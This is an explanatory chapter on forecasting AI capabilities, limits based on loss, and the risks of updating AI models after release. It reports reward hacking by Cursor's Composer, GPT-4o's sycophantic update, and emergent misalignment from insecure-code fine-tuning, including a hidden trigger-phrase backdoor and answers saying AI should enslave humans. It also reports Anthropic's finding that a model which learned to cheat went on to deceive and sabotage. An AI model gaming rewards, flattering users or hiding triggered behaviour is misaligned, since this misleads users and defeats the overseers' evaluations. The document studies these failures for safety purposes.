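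With made-up constants c = 1, γ = 0.3 and h = 1, and C measured in multiples of the smallest run, the loss is 2.00 for the smallest run, 1.50 for a run with ten times the computing power and 1.25 for one with a hundred times. A developer could solve for the constants from these three runs alone and forecast a loss of 1.13 for a run with a thousand times the smallest run's computing power, before paying for it. Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about half as much as the one before.

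According to Ganguli and colleagues, real results followed such curves with only tiny deviations across several orders of magnitude. They argue that this predictability encourages companies to build larger models because it makes the investment much less risky. A company can estimate the average improvement its money will buy, even if it can't say what the model will be able to do.

The formula's constants hold only for one recipe of data and model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and evaluated them on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest scale, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design 3.7 times. A developer using a formula fitted to the 2019 recipe would have badly underestimated what the same computing power could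 do in 2025.

### Smooth averages and sudden sums

Ganguli and colleagues show that an ability can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, using GPT-3's performance at adding three-digit numbers as an example. GPT-3 came in several sizes, measured in parameters, the connection strengths that training adjusts. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

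A model's performance on a task can stay low across a range of sizes, then rise sharply in a larger version. All versions of DeepMind's Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on a broad multiple-choice exam, where guessing would score 25%, but the version with 280 billion scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write programs, the share of programs that solved the set problem rose very little as the models grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% with the next doubling in size.

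Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's abilities to predicting the weather. A model's average performance is easier to predict than a specific ability, just as a season's average weather is easier to predict than a single day's. Addition, for example, makes up a tiny share of the text a model learns from, so a model can go from very bad to good at it with almost no effect on its average performance. The abilities they use as examples are all harmless, but harmful ones could appear in the same way.

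### Did the scoring create the jumps?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported sudden jumps in ability as models grew, which researchers call emergent abilities. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that all-or-nothing scoring caused these apparent jumps. An answer to a sum with two of its three digits correct gets no credit, so a model can improve for a long time without its score changing.

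The addition results show how this could work. Suppose an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p³, so the cube root of each published score is the per-digit accuracy that would produce it.

| Parameters in GPT-3 | Sums right | Accuracy per digit that would give this score |
|---|---|---|
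| Under 6 billion | Under 1% | Under 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The last column is calculated, not measured, and it treats digits as independent, although carrying links them. Still, while the score rose tenfold, from 8% to 80%, the estimated accuracy per digit only roughly doubled, over a thirteenfold increase in model size. A developer that had tracked accuracy on individual digits would have had some warning of the jump.

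The effect is stronger for longer tasks. If an agent must complete ten steps without a mistake, raising its reliability per step from 80% to 90% raises its success rate from 11% to 35%, and 99% reliability raises the success rate to 90%. The explanation for Gopher's exam is slightly different because each question requires only one answer. The probability the model gave to the right answer could rise steadily, while the score changed only once that probability exceeded that of each wrong answer.

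The finer measures Schaeffer describes make jumps easier to forecast, but they don't make the consequences gradual. A shopkeeper can't use a total with only two correct digits, and an agent that fails at the ninth step of a break-in doesn't get in, so the all-or-nothing score is often the right one for the people affected. A finer measure also helps only if someone chose the task and began measuring before the jump, which developers are least likely to have done for an ability they hadn't thought of.

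### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

Some researchers offered a third explanation for the jumps, that there were too few models between the small ones and the large ones. Ruan and colleagues addressed this shortage by using models that other people had already trained. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, and found that models that scored well on one test tended to score well on the others. A single weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such combinations together accounted for about 97%.

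The three combinations, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming, serve as a short description S of each model. Within a family, they rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Ruan and colleagues then link them to the error rate E on some harder task:

log(E / (1 − E)) ≈ β·S + α

The constants β and α come from fitting the equation to results from weaker models. The left-hand side turns the straight line into an S-shaped curve for E, which is almost flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again at the end. An apparent jump is then the steep part of the curve, and small differences between weak models can show where it begins.

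The method worked well on models that were not used to fit it. Using only models no stronger than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, it predicted several supposedly emergent abilities. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, it predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. These results count against the view that abilities are unpredictable in principle. But the method needs an existing test of the hard task, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has a test for. It also needs weaker models whose results on that test contain some signal.

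*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) tested how well loss predicts capability in 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. A linear formula using only the loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

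Among models with the same loss, those released later scored higher, by 6.9 points a year. That is about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models were improving overall. A model's loss comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed, and the loss doesn't reflect what this later training adds. The close fit shows that loss and ability go together, but Ivanov fitted data from existing models rather than forecasting the scores of new ones.

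### What OpenAI's loss record shows

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models back to GPT-3.5. It measured them all on one fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to them and found a break in February 2026. The loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year before the break and fell by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Someone who had extended the old line in January would have badly underestimated the fall in loss, the one quantity that is supposed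 to be predictable.

Scaling laws predict loss from the resources and recipe a developer uses, not from the date, so this doesn't refute them. OpenAI may have known in advance roughly what losses to expect, but outsiders did not know its plans. The predictability Ganguli and colleagues described is therefore available mostly to the developer.

The cause of the fast rate is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used all its delayed research at once. If so, the fast rate may be a one-time catch-up. Others suspect that AI systems are speeding up AI research, in which case the fast rate could continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.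 Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample is small. One version of the concern is that newer models train on more code. Ivanov's results weaken this version somewhat, since measuring loss on web pages instead of code made little difference for open-weight models.

Abilities did not follow the loss closely over these years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. Since February, by contrast, the loss has broken from its trend while two broad indexes of ability have not. To explain the mismatch, METR's researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*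 (Techkoll, 2026).

It is even harder to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and says that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. This means the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%, which would not have told developers to expect new mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), "I don’t know what those capabilities will be". He also warns that developers may not be testing for them yet. Ganguli and colleagues had described much the same gap between predicting loss and predicting abilities four years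 earlier.

### When one ability runs ahead

Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026, seemed to be ahead of the trend on programming tasks that models carry out as agents. One model is weak evidence that a trend has changed. The result may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have increased its computing power at an unusually high rate that it could not sustain. Models may also have begun to learn general skills for working as agents, in which case progress on such tasks could keep speeding up.

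Even a fairly small error in such a forecast could matter. If a model learned to exploit software flaws seven months earlier than the trend implied, the error would be modest for a technology forecast, but seven months is a long time for people who must repair software before attackers can use the same methods.

Developers' choices may explain why some abilities improve faster than others. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, compared several measures of progress and found that most sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible reason is that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. A curve fitted to computing power doesn't include such decisions, so anyone forecasting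 a particular ability has to guess what companies will train for.

### Setting limits by a number

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a definite milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by perplexity. The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside body to check the results.

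A limit based on a model's loss is attractive because people are bad at predicting particular abilities. It doesn't require anyone to list the harms a model might cause. A developer can usually forecast the loss of a planned run, so it would know before training whether the run was likely to cross the limit.

Loss also has an advantage over computing power, the more obvious trigger for a rule, because it at least measures what the training achieved. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A rule that began at 10²⁶ operations would have missed all of those models. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold for computing power lets through increasingly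 capable models.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese news article, include these scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability:

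| OpenAI models compared | Loss | Scores on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the stronger model. Anthropic built the index and competes with OpenAI, but Ivanov found the same kind of gap using public models and a different index. If Ivanov's result holds for the leading companies, which is far from certain, a limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most.

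Kaplan's second objection is that companies could raise a model's loss without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite and it would satisfy any limit on loss, however capable it was. A regulator would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

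A cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains models this way in thousands of practice environments, and says it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 150, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim warns that a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's for this reason. In principle, the companies could easily fix this by measuring loss on the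 same text and dividing by its length in characters, but they would have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data.

Kaplan also wants developers to track the ability of the fully trained model, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but much harder to forecast before training. A company can estimate in advance whether a run will reach a loss of 0.70, but it may have to build the model to find out whether the model can evade a monitor. A limit on loss therefore seems most useful as an early trigger for wider testing, with developers using the test results to decide whether to continue.

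### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Developers can fairly safely extrapolate broad averages of model performance over a few months. The record score on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 144.63 at the end of March 2025 and 155.07 on 11 December. A straight line through those points gives 158.51 for 5 March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released that day, scored 158.55. The match is partly luck, because each score is uncertain by a couple of points either way, but a company could still have used the line to budget for the next quarter.

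The same kind of line can predict poorly over several years. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, that the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI's models accounted for most of that change, and progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Both accelerations may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which the companies would have adopted at different times. A line drawn in early 2024 would have been close for a few months and then fallen further below the index each year.

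Forecasts for a particular task can also be accurate if a test for it exists and weaker models already show some sign of the ability. The insurer could probably use results from a few generations of models to predict how well the next one will handle refund questions. It has much less basis for predicting when a model will first be able to manage a patient's prescriptions from start to finish, and none for predicting an ability that nobody has thought to test.

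## What changes when a system keeps learning or is updated after release?

A test describes a model at one moment, but customers may use the model for months or years. Most language models do not learn from their users during that time, although people often say that AI systems do. A model's behaviour depends on its weights (another name for its parameters), and in most products these stay the same while people use the model. If the model kept learning, every test result would be out of date almost at once. The insurer's chatbot may still behave differently in June than in January, but usually not because it has learned from its users.

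### Five sources of change

| Source of change | What it could mean for the insurer | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | The model adjusts to customers' reactions while it is answering other customers | Yes, continually |
| Periodic retraining | Every quarter, staff train the model again on recent enquiries | Yes, on a schedule |
| Developer updates | The supplier substitutes a version trained to sound friendlier | Usually, when the supplier chooses |
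| Memory and tools around a fixed model | The chatbot starts keeping notes on each customer | No |
| A changing world | A new law alters who can claim a refund | No |

A change in the world is the easiest of these to miss. If the refund law changes and nobody rewrites the insurer's thousand test enquiries, the chatbot will keep getting the same high score while giving customers wrong answers. After a developer update, the questions may still be good, but the score came from testing the previous model.

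### How far deployed systems learn from use

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a developer usually trains a language model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and then releases it. The developer may use feedback from users to train a new version, but it does so separately and evaluates that version too. A chatbot can remember a customer's name because software stores the name and adds it to the model's input. In January 2026, the initiative judged that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the leading models.

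The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network overwrites old knowledge as it learns something new. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says the experimental models that learn continually are nowhere near the scale of a consumer product. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* expects companies to adopt memory and revised instructions first, because these are cheap and people can inspect and reverse them. Companies may never need to go further, since *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers it plausible that longer inputs and better retrieval around a frozen model will be enough for practical purposes.

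How easily a system can be repaired depends heavily on where it stores what it has learned. If the insurer's chatbot retrieves a harmful document, staff can delete it. But if training has built a harmful behavior into the weights, nobody has a reliable way to remove only that behavior, so the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an older copy.

The clearest exceptions to the frozen model come from the coding tool Cursor. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company released a new version, gathered users' reactions to it and had data for the next round of training within two hours. They call this unusual, since most providers release a new model only every few months.

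The training used reinforcement learning with a simple kind of reward. In their example, the model scores 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) shows that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. The improvement was that programmers had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

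By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they could release a new version every five hours, or up to 33 a week. They ran a set of tests on each version before release. Users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies, and 2.3% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code.

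The team also found that training had twice taught the model to exploit the reward. The system originally discarded any example with an incorrect tool call, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

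Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because people with work to finish complain. That seems right for broken tool calls, but less convincing when users like the behaviour that harms them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Keeping a system up to date by retraining it on fresh data is harder if the system has influenced the events that the data records. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

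In ordinary machine learning, the developer looks for the model with the lowest average error on one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using that model. The performative risk of the model is its average error on the data it brings about:

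PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one case and ℓ measures the model's error on it. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that the first model produces. Retraining a stable model on those data gives the same model.

Some invented numbers show how a bank might reach such a point. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point to actual defaults. If q is the predicted risk, the actual default rate is

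10% + 0.5q

The bank's first model, trained on loans at the ordinary interest rate, predicts that 10% of borrowers will default. The bank raises its rates accordingly, and 15% default. The retrained model predicts 15%, the bank raises rates again, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 18.75%, then 19.4%, and settles at 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome. An auditor comparing the two would find the model perfectly calibrated, although twice as many people default as would have at the ordinary rate.

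Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable point if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model has a sufficiently small effect on the data. In the example, the effect is small enough because each added point of predicted risk raises the default rate by less than one point. If it raised the rate by 1.2 points, the predictions would go from 10% to 22%, 36% and 54%, and keep rising until the bank expected everybody to default.

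A stable model also may not be the best one. The bank's stable model has an average squared error of 0.16, while a model that predicted no defaults would leave everyone on the ordinary rate and have an error of 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and best models lie close together under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes later methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps, and others that protect underrepresented groups. Slower retraining would still bring the bank to 20%, but more gradually.

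### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Police forces have used software to decide where to send officers, based on records of past crime. Officers record more crime wherever they go, and the software uses these new records in its next decision. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two areas, where officers have a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to area A and an 11% chance on each visit to area B. If the software learns only from crimes that officers discover, and sends officers to each area in proportion to the crimes recorded there, every patrol in the model eventually goes to B.

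In a simplified version, the force has 1,000 patrol shifts a month. It divides them equally in the first month, and after that in proportion to the crimes its officers recorded the month before.

| Updates so far | Shifts in A | Shifts in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 1 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 2 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
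| 50 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

If the aim is to match patrols to crime, the first update is correct, because A has 47.6% of the crime. The next update is wrong because the software counts B's extra crime again, on top of the extra patrols B has already received. Once all the patrols are in B, the arrangement is stable in Perdomo's sense, because every new record comes from B and the retrained model still predicts that the crime is there.

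The table contains the data needed to avoid this. Dividing the crimes recorded in each area by the shifts worked there gives about 10% and 11% every month, at least while A still has enough patrols to measure the rate. The fault therefore lies in treating recorded crime as actual crime, and Ensign and colleagues show that changing the software's inputs can prevent the runaway without rebuilding the software.

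Crimes that residents report also help, because people can report them whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports carry the same weight as discoveries and match the true crime rates, Ensign's formula gives A 46.4% of the patrols in the long run, close to its fair share. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, A gets 37.6%. Real reporting rates differ between neighbourhoods for reasons other than crime, so the software would probably do worse than these figures suggest.

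All this is modelling. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, found that simulated patrols covered the neighbourhoods less evenly after about a year than on the first day. That agrees with the theory, but a simulation with the loop built in can't show how strong the loop is in a real police force, where commanders may overrule the software.

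*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes feedback loops in deployed public services. One Mexican system helps decide which households get social support, and that support changes the households that appear in its later data. Another predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care, and the clinic's efforts to reach them become part of the records used to train its successor. The paper treats this kind of drift as inevitable in any system that informs decisions. Unlike the patrol loop, both of these could be producing the results people want. When the clinic keeps a patient in care who was predicted to drop out, the prediction turns out wrong because the clinic succeeded.

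General-purpose models have a similar loop, because text they produce ends up online and in the training data of later models. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* warns that errors could compound across model generations, and notes that training on machine-written text degrades a model in some circumstances. It adds that such text was central to building reasoning models, so training on it isn't inherently harmful.

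### Tay

Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, is the best-known example of a system corrupted by its users. Microsoft put it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and promised, Fortune (2016) reported, that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Users soon had it posting racist abuse and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 messages. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

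Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weaker evidence about online learning than its fame suggests. Tay posted many of its worst messages because users told it to repeat what they typed, though others were not repetitions, such as its reply that the Holocaust "was made up". At the time, Microsoft attributed the inappropriate replies to learning, but outsiders never found out whether the repeating was a built-in feature or learned, or how much Tay's weights changed, if at all.

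Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, is better evidence about a change of users. Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, which had held more than 40 million conversations apparently without a major incident. But Xiaoice served a different public on different platforms, so its record did not show what people on Twitter would try. Accounts of the precautions Microsoft took with Tay vary. Fortune found no sign of automated filters on particular terms, while Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*) that Tay had some filters for vulgarity but no safeguards against trolls. Anyone who had moderated a large internet forum could have foreseen the attack, though Microsoft did not.

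### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

Nine years later, in April 2025, a much more careful process failed in a less obvious way when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version of the model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

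OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. For each update, staff tested many small training adjustments separately and then combined them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up and a penalty for those marked with a thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

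A small shift in rewards can reverse which answer scores higher. In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 30% of the total reward, the frank reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 35%, the flattering reply wins by 0.705 to 0.695, and training then pushes the model towards flattery whenever it faces that choice. This is how two adjustments could each pass a test alone but fail when combined.

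Before release, the model did well on automated tests. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of people and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time and had published guidelines against flattery by the model, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company decided to release the update because the other results were good and only a few testers had concerns.

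The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. Flattery that earns approval in training will probably earn it in the test too. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, OpenAI admitted relying too much on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy a flattering answer and regret acting on it a month later, but neither the reward nor the test would record that regret.

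OpenAI withdrew the flattering model quickly. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to do without causing new faults. Users therefore had the flattering model for up to five days.

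OpenAI had not expected much from the update and barely announced it. It has since said that no launch is small, and that it will hold back a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good. It also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. Because people's use of the model had changed along with the model itself, a flaw in its manner that might once have been only irritating had become a risk to people in distress.

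OpenAI had foreseen this harm but had no test for it and no rule that gave some weight to its testers' unease.

### Why small changes can have wide effects

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, gives a general reason why engineers find it hard to change one part of a machine learning system without affecting the rest. Sculley and colleagues call it entanglement, and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes all its inputs together, so a change to one input can alter how much the model relies on every other.

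Suppose the insurer predicts a car's yearly repair costs at £50 for each year of its age plus £20 for each thousand kilometres it has been driven, and its customers typically drive 10,000 kilometres a year. The insurer stops recording mileage and retrains the model. The new model adds £250 for each year of age, because age now also stands in for mileage. Its predictions for typical cars are as good as before, but for a ten-year-old car that has been driven only 10,000 kilometres, the prediction rises from £700 to £2,500. Nobody deliberately changed the weight on age, and if such cars are rare, the error would barely affect the model's average score.

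Sculley and colleagues called problems like this technical debt, a programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. De Unánue and Sobrino object that the metaphor implies a debt-free state, which they think no deployed system can reach. An engineer can still reduce the debt, for instance by checking unusual cars separately.

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained a security flaw without mentioning it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were what the researchers called misaligned, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, or dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave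 no such answers. The researchers selected the questions because they drew out the effect, so the 20% is not a rate for ordinary conversation.

Their control experiments are more informative than the headline figure. When they kept the insecure code but had the user explain that it was for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. The flawed code alone was not enough to cause the misbehaviour, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered. In another version, they added a trigger phrase to the prompts with insecure answers. The resulting model misbehaved when the phrase was present and hardly ever otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model.

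OpenAI researchers offered an explanation in June 2025. Inside such models, they found a pattern of activity associated with morally dubious characters in the text the models had first learned from. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened this pattern, and the researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by directly strengthening or weakening the pattern. On this account, the model had already learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, and the insecure code made it more likely to imitate the morally dubious ones, whatever the task. A few hundred examples of good answers were enough to reverse most of the misbehaviour.

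That November, Anthropic researchers found a similar effect without planting any insecure code. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage work. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This gives some reason to take exploits like Composer's broken tool calls seriously even when they do users very little harm.

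*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* takes the insecure-code result as a sign that safety failures in general-purpose models may be connected. This makes it hard for developers to choose what to retest after an update. If the model behind the insurer's chatbot were updated to change its coding skills, few people would think to check its advice to customers who say they are bored.

### Updates as repairs

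Developers also use updates to repair faults. OpenAI ended GPT-4o's flattery by changing both the model's instructions and the model itself, and Cursor removed both reward exploits by retraining. A rule that slowed every change would have kept the flattering version of GPT-4o in use for longer.

Freezing a system does not keep it safe either, because the conditions it is used in change. A coding assistant trained in January has no training data on software released in March. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict maintenance needs at the engineering company Bosch, where 25 product configurations came into use over five years. A model trained on the early configurations has to make predictions for machines making products that did not exist when it was trained, while the early products are still in production.

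The Bosch comparison mostly covered ways of updating a model. Methods designed to learn new configurations without forgetting old ones reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives including plain fine-tuning, online learning and a separate model for each configuration. So whether an update preserves what already worked may matter more than the choice between updating and freezing.

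The same problem applies to safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing to protect it from later training. Its hypothetical example is a coding assistant that learns from users who object to refusals. Most of these users have legitimate reasons, so complying usually pleases them, and over thousands of conversations the model refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it. Nobody has shown this happening in a leading product, but the mechanism is the same one that led GPT-4o to flatter users.

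Frequent updates also multiply the work of testing. If a system is updated every five hours, or about 33 times a week, running 10,000 tests on each version means 330,000 tests a week. Computers can run that many, but the only warning about GPT-4o's behaviour before launch came from people who had spent a long time talking to it, and five hours is too short for that. A developer could reserve such testing for larger updates, but it might misjudge which ones are large, as OpenAI did when it thought its April update was subtle.

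Restoring an earlier version is the most dependable repair, but it requires a saved copy known to be better. A company that releases distinct versions, even every five hours, can keep such a copy. If a system changed after every conversation, it would be harder to tell which version to restore, or which one had harmed a particular customer. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) lists continuous learning among four features of AI that make it difficult for victims to prove what caused their injury.

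The insurer could ask its supplier to keep providing the exact version it tested. The test results would then remain valid for the old questions, and a friendlier model would not replace that version without warning. But the insurer would also keep every fault in that version until it had tested a replacement, and customers could still start asking about subjects the tests did not cover.

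## How do connections between systems make failures spread?

An insurer that keeps using the exact model it tested can still be harmed by a fault in something connected to the model, such as the pharmacy's ordering system or the servers the model runs on. Researchers studied such accidents in power stations and aircraft long before language models had access to other software.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, showed that the way parts fit together can matter as much as their number. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make equally complex watches of about 1,000 parts each. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten larger units, so an interruption undoes only the few parts he has put together in the current unit.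 With a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000.

### Normal accidents

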